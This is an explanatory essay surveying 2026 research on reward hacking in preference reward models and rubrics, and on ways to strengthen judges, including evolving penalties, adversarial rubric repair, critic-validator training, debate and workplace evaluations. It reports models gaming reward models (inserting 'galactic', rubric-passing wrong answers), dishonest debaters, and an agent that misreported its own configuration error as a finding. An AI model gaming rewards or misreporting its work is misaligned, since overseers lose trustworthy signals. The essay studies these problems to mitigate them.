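A reward model has no list of criteria to drop, so Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, built a list of penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent answers, looked for suspicious patterns in the ones that the reward model scored highly, and could add one penalty to the list. A smaller model then checked every new answer against the list and subtracted 0.5 from its score for each fault.

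Baldo and colleagues tested this on short stories, using the reward model that Fein and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes. Without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. The share of the model's private reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored that reasoning. The original POLARIS rubric had encouraged purple prose in much the same way.

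They ran the same test on a model that acted as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Separate benchmarks served as the gold scores:

| Task | Training | Peak | Steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |
| Counselling (MindEval) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
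| Counselling (MindEval) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |

Unlike random dropout, the penalties also clearly raised the peak. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. But when Kimi-K3 judged the same benchmark, the later scores were 4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without, a difference similar to that in GLM 5.2's scores.

Baldo and colleagues tried to fix the counselling reward model by retraining it with about 15,000 additional pairs, which contrasted good replies with ones showing the faults they had found. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after), and a model trained against it still overoptimised, mostly through faults that the new pairs didn't target.

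The penalties also come too late to prevent a fault from appearing. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew just as fast with the method as without it, until a penalty for that opening was added.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a rubric's faults in advance in *Rubric Armor*. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, a second confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric until the answer loses marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

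For a question about the capital of France, the first rubric checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric added a check for that error.

On nine sets of paired answers, rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The rubrics hardly got longer, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers.

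Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for response length, rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics and 18.2% with the one-attempt rubrics. These are final scores, so they show that the repaired rubrics were better, but not whether a model trained for longer would learn to exploit them.

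Fan and Yoon instead address the judge's misreading. Their judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used, so an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.1. Their full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 points compared with training against an ordinary fixed judge. It also changed the rubrics during training and added a reading-comprehension reward, so the gain can't all be attributed to the lowest-score rule.

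### Critics whose objections something else checks

All of these repairs still rely on a language model's judgment at some point. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find possible errors, but an outside validator decides whether they are real. One model writes a biography, and a second, the critic, picks the fact most likely to be wrong. The validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the writer does. Both models learn from the results.

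This saves a lot of checking. If a biography contains 20 facts and one is wrong, checking a fact at random finds the error only 5% of the time, while a good critic may find it at once. These are results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Share of facts correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | None |
| Reward model | 72.3% | None |
| Checking every fact | 86.7% | 439,000 |
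| Critic and validator | 88.9% | 77,000 |

The method also worked for programs, where the critic proposes a test that the code might fail. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on coding benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 after training on the problems' existing tests.

Two further experiments, with the smaller Qwen3-4B, tested what the validator and the critic each contribute. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. When the critic stopped learning, the share was 82.5%, slightly above the full method's 81.7%. This was partly because the writer wrote fewer facts, with 17.8 correct ones per biography compared with 21.6 under the full method.

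This method can work only where a validator can check the critic's objections. A validator can check a birth date against Wikipedia or run a test on a computer, although a faulty test suite can still give the wrong result. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories, but they don't test it there. If a critic pointed out that a character's eyes change colour, another model could check the text, but no comparable check could settle whether the ending was flat.

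### Judges that improve with the model

A fixed judge may also become too weak to tell a model's good answers from its better ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge along with the model. A challenger sets tasks, a solver answers them and a judge scores the answers. The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly, so the tasks get harder.

If the judge learned from its own verdicts, it would reinforce its own mistakes, as R-Zero did with majority answers. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of answers, using the way each answer was produced to decide which one should win:

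- The solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer that the system builds by splitting the task into parts should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

These assumptions are not always true. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, and in the first round it preferred the answer built from parts only 21.1% of the time. By its judgment, almost four in five of those labels were wrong. That 21.1% rose above 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. Meanwhile, the solver's win rate against the challenger fell from 87.9% to about 66%.

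Qwen3-4B-Base improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and a similar system peaked after two:

| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge that keeps learning | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Continuing to train the judge accounts for about 40% of the gain on open-ended tasks and less than a fifth on checkable ones. The rest came without any change to the judge.

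J-Zero's connection to human preferences comes mainly from its initial judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preference data from people and AI. After that, J-Zero adds no new data, and the judge depends on the two assumptions about which answers are better. If splitting a story into parts made it complete but lifeless, the judge would learn to score lifeless stories higher, and nothing in the loop would correct it.

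*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* keeps a small judge fixed and trains a second model to write its rubrics. The rubric writer earns a reward when its rubrics lead the judge to rank two answers correctly. Both answers come from the model being trained, so this method also needs a rule for deciding which one is better.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, has a firmer check on its evaluators. It searches for better AI agents by having them edit their own code, and searches for better evaluators at the same time. The evaluators stay fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the system tests the current evaluator and new ones on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher. The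 system then deletes the old evaluator's scores so it doesn't rank agents by a mixture of standards.

Deleting scores means evaluating some agents again, so the gaps between checkpoints double to limit the repeats. If every replacement required repeating all the evaluations so far, a search with 1,024 evaluations and checkpoints after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 would add at most 1,023 repeats. Under the same assumption, a checkpoint after every evaluation could add more than 500,000.

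Iacob and colleagues used the Red Queen system to develop agents that write research papers. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the best agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for an agent developed with a fixed evaluator. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system itself, but without it the best agent's acceptance rate is still about 1.7 times the other agent's. Individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the best agent's papers, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are included. The average also measures only acceptance by AI reviewers, not whether the research is sound.

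Results on proofs were less clear. The best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system built by hand, but the hand-built system earned full marks more often (55.0% against 48.3%).

The fixed examples stop the evaluator from drifting, but they also limit what it can learn to recognise. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and tried adding a second goal. Their reviewers had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones, so the researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the old reviewer had accepted. New reviewers were still scored on the examples with known answers, so they could not do well by rejecting everything.

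### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way to strengthen a judge in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The model trains by self-play, with the person's verdict as the reward.

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero's self-play in Go as a debate of this kind. A beginner can't tell who is ahead midway through a game between experts. But each move is like a claim that the opponent must answer, and when the game is over, the beginner can find the winner by counting. The judge needs to understand only the rules, because the players do the difficult reasoning. Debate applies the same idea to questions. If one side makes a false claim, the other can attack the claim's weakest point, and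 the argument narrows to something a person can check.

The paper supports this with a result from complexity theory. A judge who can check only short arguments can settle any problem in the class NP with the help of one expert. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class most researchers believe is much larger.

In a small experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters chose using Monte Carlo tree search. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

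The main objection to debate is that an honest debater may not be able to show where a false argument goes wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step to attack, and a guess would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. In Go, by contrast, a player can refute a bad plan by playing on until the rules decide the game. A human judge may also prefer the more persuasive debater, whether or not that debater is right.

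Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2025 with a version of debate in which the second debater estimates how likely each step is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. They proved that honest arguments can win under certain assumptions, including that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of AI judges from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some exact evidence.

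Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael tested the self-play part of the proposal the same year. Training models to win debates raised an AI judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. This is encouraging because it suggests that competition led the models to make better arguments, not just more persuasive ones.

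Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also in 2024, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, as in mathematics questions, debate was sometimes better and sometimes worse than having the judge answer directly.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers had to know whether the judge was right. They don't show whether debate would help a judge choose between two essays. The debaters might correct each other about a date or a contradiction, but if they disagreed about which essay was more moving, there might be no fact for the judge to check.

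## Whether training on checkable tasks improves work that has no checker

Building a reliable judge for every kind of writing and research would take a long time and may be impossible for some. An alternative is to train a model mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, and rely on the skills carrying over to other work.

Some skills learned on checkable tasks would plausibly carry over to work that has no checker. To write long proofs, a model has to keep track of many conditions, notice when a plan is failing and go back to find the mistake. The same habits could help it notice that a museum is offering free entry on a day when it is closed. A model also has to judge what matters when it chooses which intermediate results to prove. However, it learns that judgement from whether the proof succeeds, and an essay has no equivalent result.

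There is no obvious reason why training on checkable tasks would improve a model's taste. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times. One answer is right and clearly explained, one is right but rambling, and two are wrong. Both right answers earn the same reward, so GRPO makes the rambling one more likely as well as the clear one.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Training on checked mathematics differs from training on rated conversation in both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that its developers had not yet trained as an assistant. Every version used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts from one or more of these sources:

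- Mathematics: competition problems with known answers.
- Web: questions with known answers in many subjects, mostly science and engineering.
- Chat: open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

For the first two sources, the reward came from either a verifier, which compared the final answer with the known one, or a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing the known answer. Chat prompts have no known answers, so only the reward model could score the responses.

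The two open-ended tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, use an LLM judge to compare the model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. A higher score means that the judge preferred the new model's responses more often, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length. MATH500 and HumanEval test mathematics and programming:

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
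| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training with a verifier brought the AlpacaEval 2 score to only 29.9 or 35.1. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many web prompts, scored 30.3, so more training of this kind may not help much.

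How much the reward mattered depended on the prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 4.4 points with mathematics prompts, but by 12.7 with web prompts. Keeping the reward model and replacing the mathematics prompts with chat prompts raised the score by 26.9 points, from 34.3 to 61.2. A reward model can teach a model to write better responses only if some correct responses to a prompt can be better than others, and correct responses to competition problems differ little in quality. The experiment couldn't test chat prompts without a reward model, because no verifier can score the responses.

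Skills carried over much better from chat to mathematics. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics, but the model trained on them scored 79.2 on MATH500, almost the same as the model trained on checked mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned from people's preferences to recognise correct reasoning. The model trained on checked mathematics still did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% compared with 11.7% for the model trained on chat.

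The model may also have had much of this ability before training. On those hardest problems, it initially succeeded in 7.7% of single attempts, but it solved 33.3% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. After training on checked mathematics, the figures were 14.3% and 38.9%. Training therefore mostly helped the model solve more often the problems it could already sometimes solve, which might not require much practice in mathematics.

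### How much of the improvement was transfer

Training on checked mathematics alone raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, but some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the model's responses ran to the length limit before this training, compared with 3.2% afterward.

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to act as an assistant. Training on checked mathematics raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1. The small gain from mathematics suggests that much of Qwen's improvement was in basic assistant behaviour. But Llama also gained only about three points on MATH500, so it had less new mathematical skill to transfer to chat.

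An earlier experiment found more transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning improved its performance in other fields, but training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks. The tests outside mathematics mostly had known answers, so they are better evidence about reasoning in other subjects than about taste. Yin and colleagues also found that imitating worked solutions did little for open-ended answers, which scored 5.2 on AlpacaEval 2.

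Yin and colleagues trained Qwen first on mathematics with checked answers and then on chat. The model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than either kind of training achieved alone, but it scored only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.2 after chat training alone. When they reversed the order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2.

### What the model judges may have missed

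No people scored the open-ended answers. The judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which could share the reward model's tastes. Yin and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.8 Flash score three of the models again on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Qwen2's score | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 |
| Web with verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 |
| Chat with reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 |

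The order is the same, but the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one shrinks from 31 points to 13. The size of the lead also depends on the reward model. With two smaller reward models, training on chat gave scores of about 54 instead of 61.

The chat-trained model's lead could also come from its longer answers. Its typical answer on AlpacaEval 2 was 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the verifier-trained models. When Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one by 77.0 to 62.8. Length therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap, but the judge and the reward model could still both give higher scores to, say, a confident tone.

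The experiment is good evidence that small models don't learn to write better conversational answers just by practising mathematics. A larger version of Qwen, with 8 billion weights, gave a similar result, scoring 35.6 after training on checked mathematics and 63.6 after training on chat. But the models wrote short answers without reasoning at length first. A much larger model that spends hours on a research report could benefit more from planning and error-finding.

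### Testing models on an organisation's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested larger models on tasks from its own staff's work. The staff mark the results by the standard they expect of an employee. In the October 2026 round, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

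Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it crammed in too much information. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart from the same instructions.

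GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Somebody could check for this error by raising the limit and running the experiment again, but it was hard to suspect that the result needed checking. A training task that supplies its own verifier gives a model little practice at that.

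In November, Hong (2026) reported a new round of tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make them poor judges of their own training.

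Epoch's results are more relevant to real work than those of a chat benchmark, but they provide less evidence about transfer. Developers train these models on many kinds of task and reward, so the test can't isolate the effect of training on checkable tasks. Epoch also leaves out tasks that models can now do. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

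METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has found similar weaknesses. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, says METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities.

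In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) disagrees about the gap. He argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is about two years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. In his view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer. He also thinks skills carry over from more checkable tasks. He acknowledges that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

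The two claims are easier to reconcile than they look. METR's original measurements had the length of task that models could complete doubling every four months. Suppose open-ended tasks improve at the same rate but stay two years, or six doublings, behind:

| Time | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 64 hours | 1 hour | 63 hours |
| In 4 months | 128 hours | 2 hours | 126 hours |
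| In 8 months | 256 hours | 4 hours | 252 hours |

The difference in hours doubles every four months even though the delay stays the same, so a growing gap doesn't mean that progress on open-ended work has stalled. The delay is more useful for predicting when models will be able to do a particular job. It is uncertain whether the delay really is constant, because few open-ended tests have run long enough with the same tasks and standards.

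The best evidence of rapid improvement comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and video. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects meeting this standard rose from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder, the two results were eight months apart.

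Some of that increase came from better software around the models. In the later tests, a second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The result is still encouraging for open-ended work because people made the final judgements, but about 84% of the projects fell short.

Epoch's scores also suggest recent progress on open-ended work, if the tasks and marking were comparable. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, compared with 65% for Fable 5.1 in October. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra, so not every new model improved.

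AI's success rate also depends on the standard its work is held to. Researchers at MIT estimated that AI's success rate on a set of text-based work tasks was rising by up to 11 percentage points a year, as Fortune (2026) reported. They expect most models to complete 80% to 95% of such tasks by 2029, but only to a "minimally sufficient" level. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about using AI at work, applies a much higher standard, judging that a video Fable 5.2 made from a single request showed the creativity of a human expert. That is one person's opinion of one video, and he also found areas where the model was well behind people.

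None of these results settles whether practice on checkable tasks caused the improvement, because AI companies also train with reward models, rubrics and human examples. A stronger test would repeat Yin and colleagues' comparison on a leading model, with people judging long pieces of work.

### Learning from consequences

A model can also be rewarded according to what happens after it acts. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that a model rewarded for pleasing a human judge can't discover strategies the judge fails to appreciate. An expert who marks a plan before anyone tries it is guessing how it will turn out. Silver and Sutton want agents to act over long periods and learn from the measured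 effects. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results.

People can still supply the reward if they report on something they experienced. Someone who has eaten a cake gives better evidence of whether it tastes good than an expert who has only read the recipe.

Measuring real-world results could help with some kinds of writing. For example, a residents' group can count how many people come to a meeting after reading its notice. The count adds information about the world that a model doesn't get by grading its own drafts.

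It would be slow, though. Suppose one version of the notice brings 10% of households and another brings 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the group would need to send each version to about 3,800 households. Training takes many thousands of comparisons, and many minor changes in wording would have effects far too small to measure this way.

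The measurement can also reward the wrong thing. For example, a notice that falsely promised free food might fill the hall. Silver and Sutton propose using users' feedback to adjust which measurements count, so residents' complaints about the missing food would change the reward. This would correct faults that people notice and report, but it would again rely on human judgement, and a model could learn to please the people who give the feedback.

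Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience in the physical world takes time, and that this may limit how fast AI can improve itself. It would also limit what a writer could learn from consequences. A writer can find out within weeks how many people attended a meeting, but a history book may take years to change how its readers think about a war.
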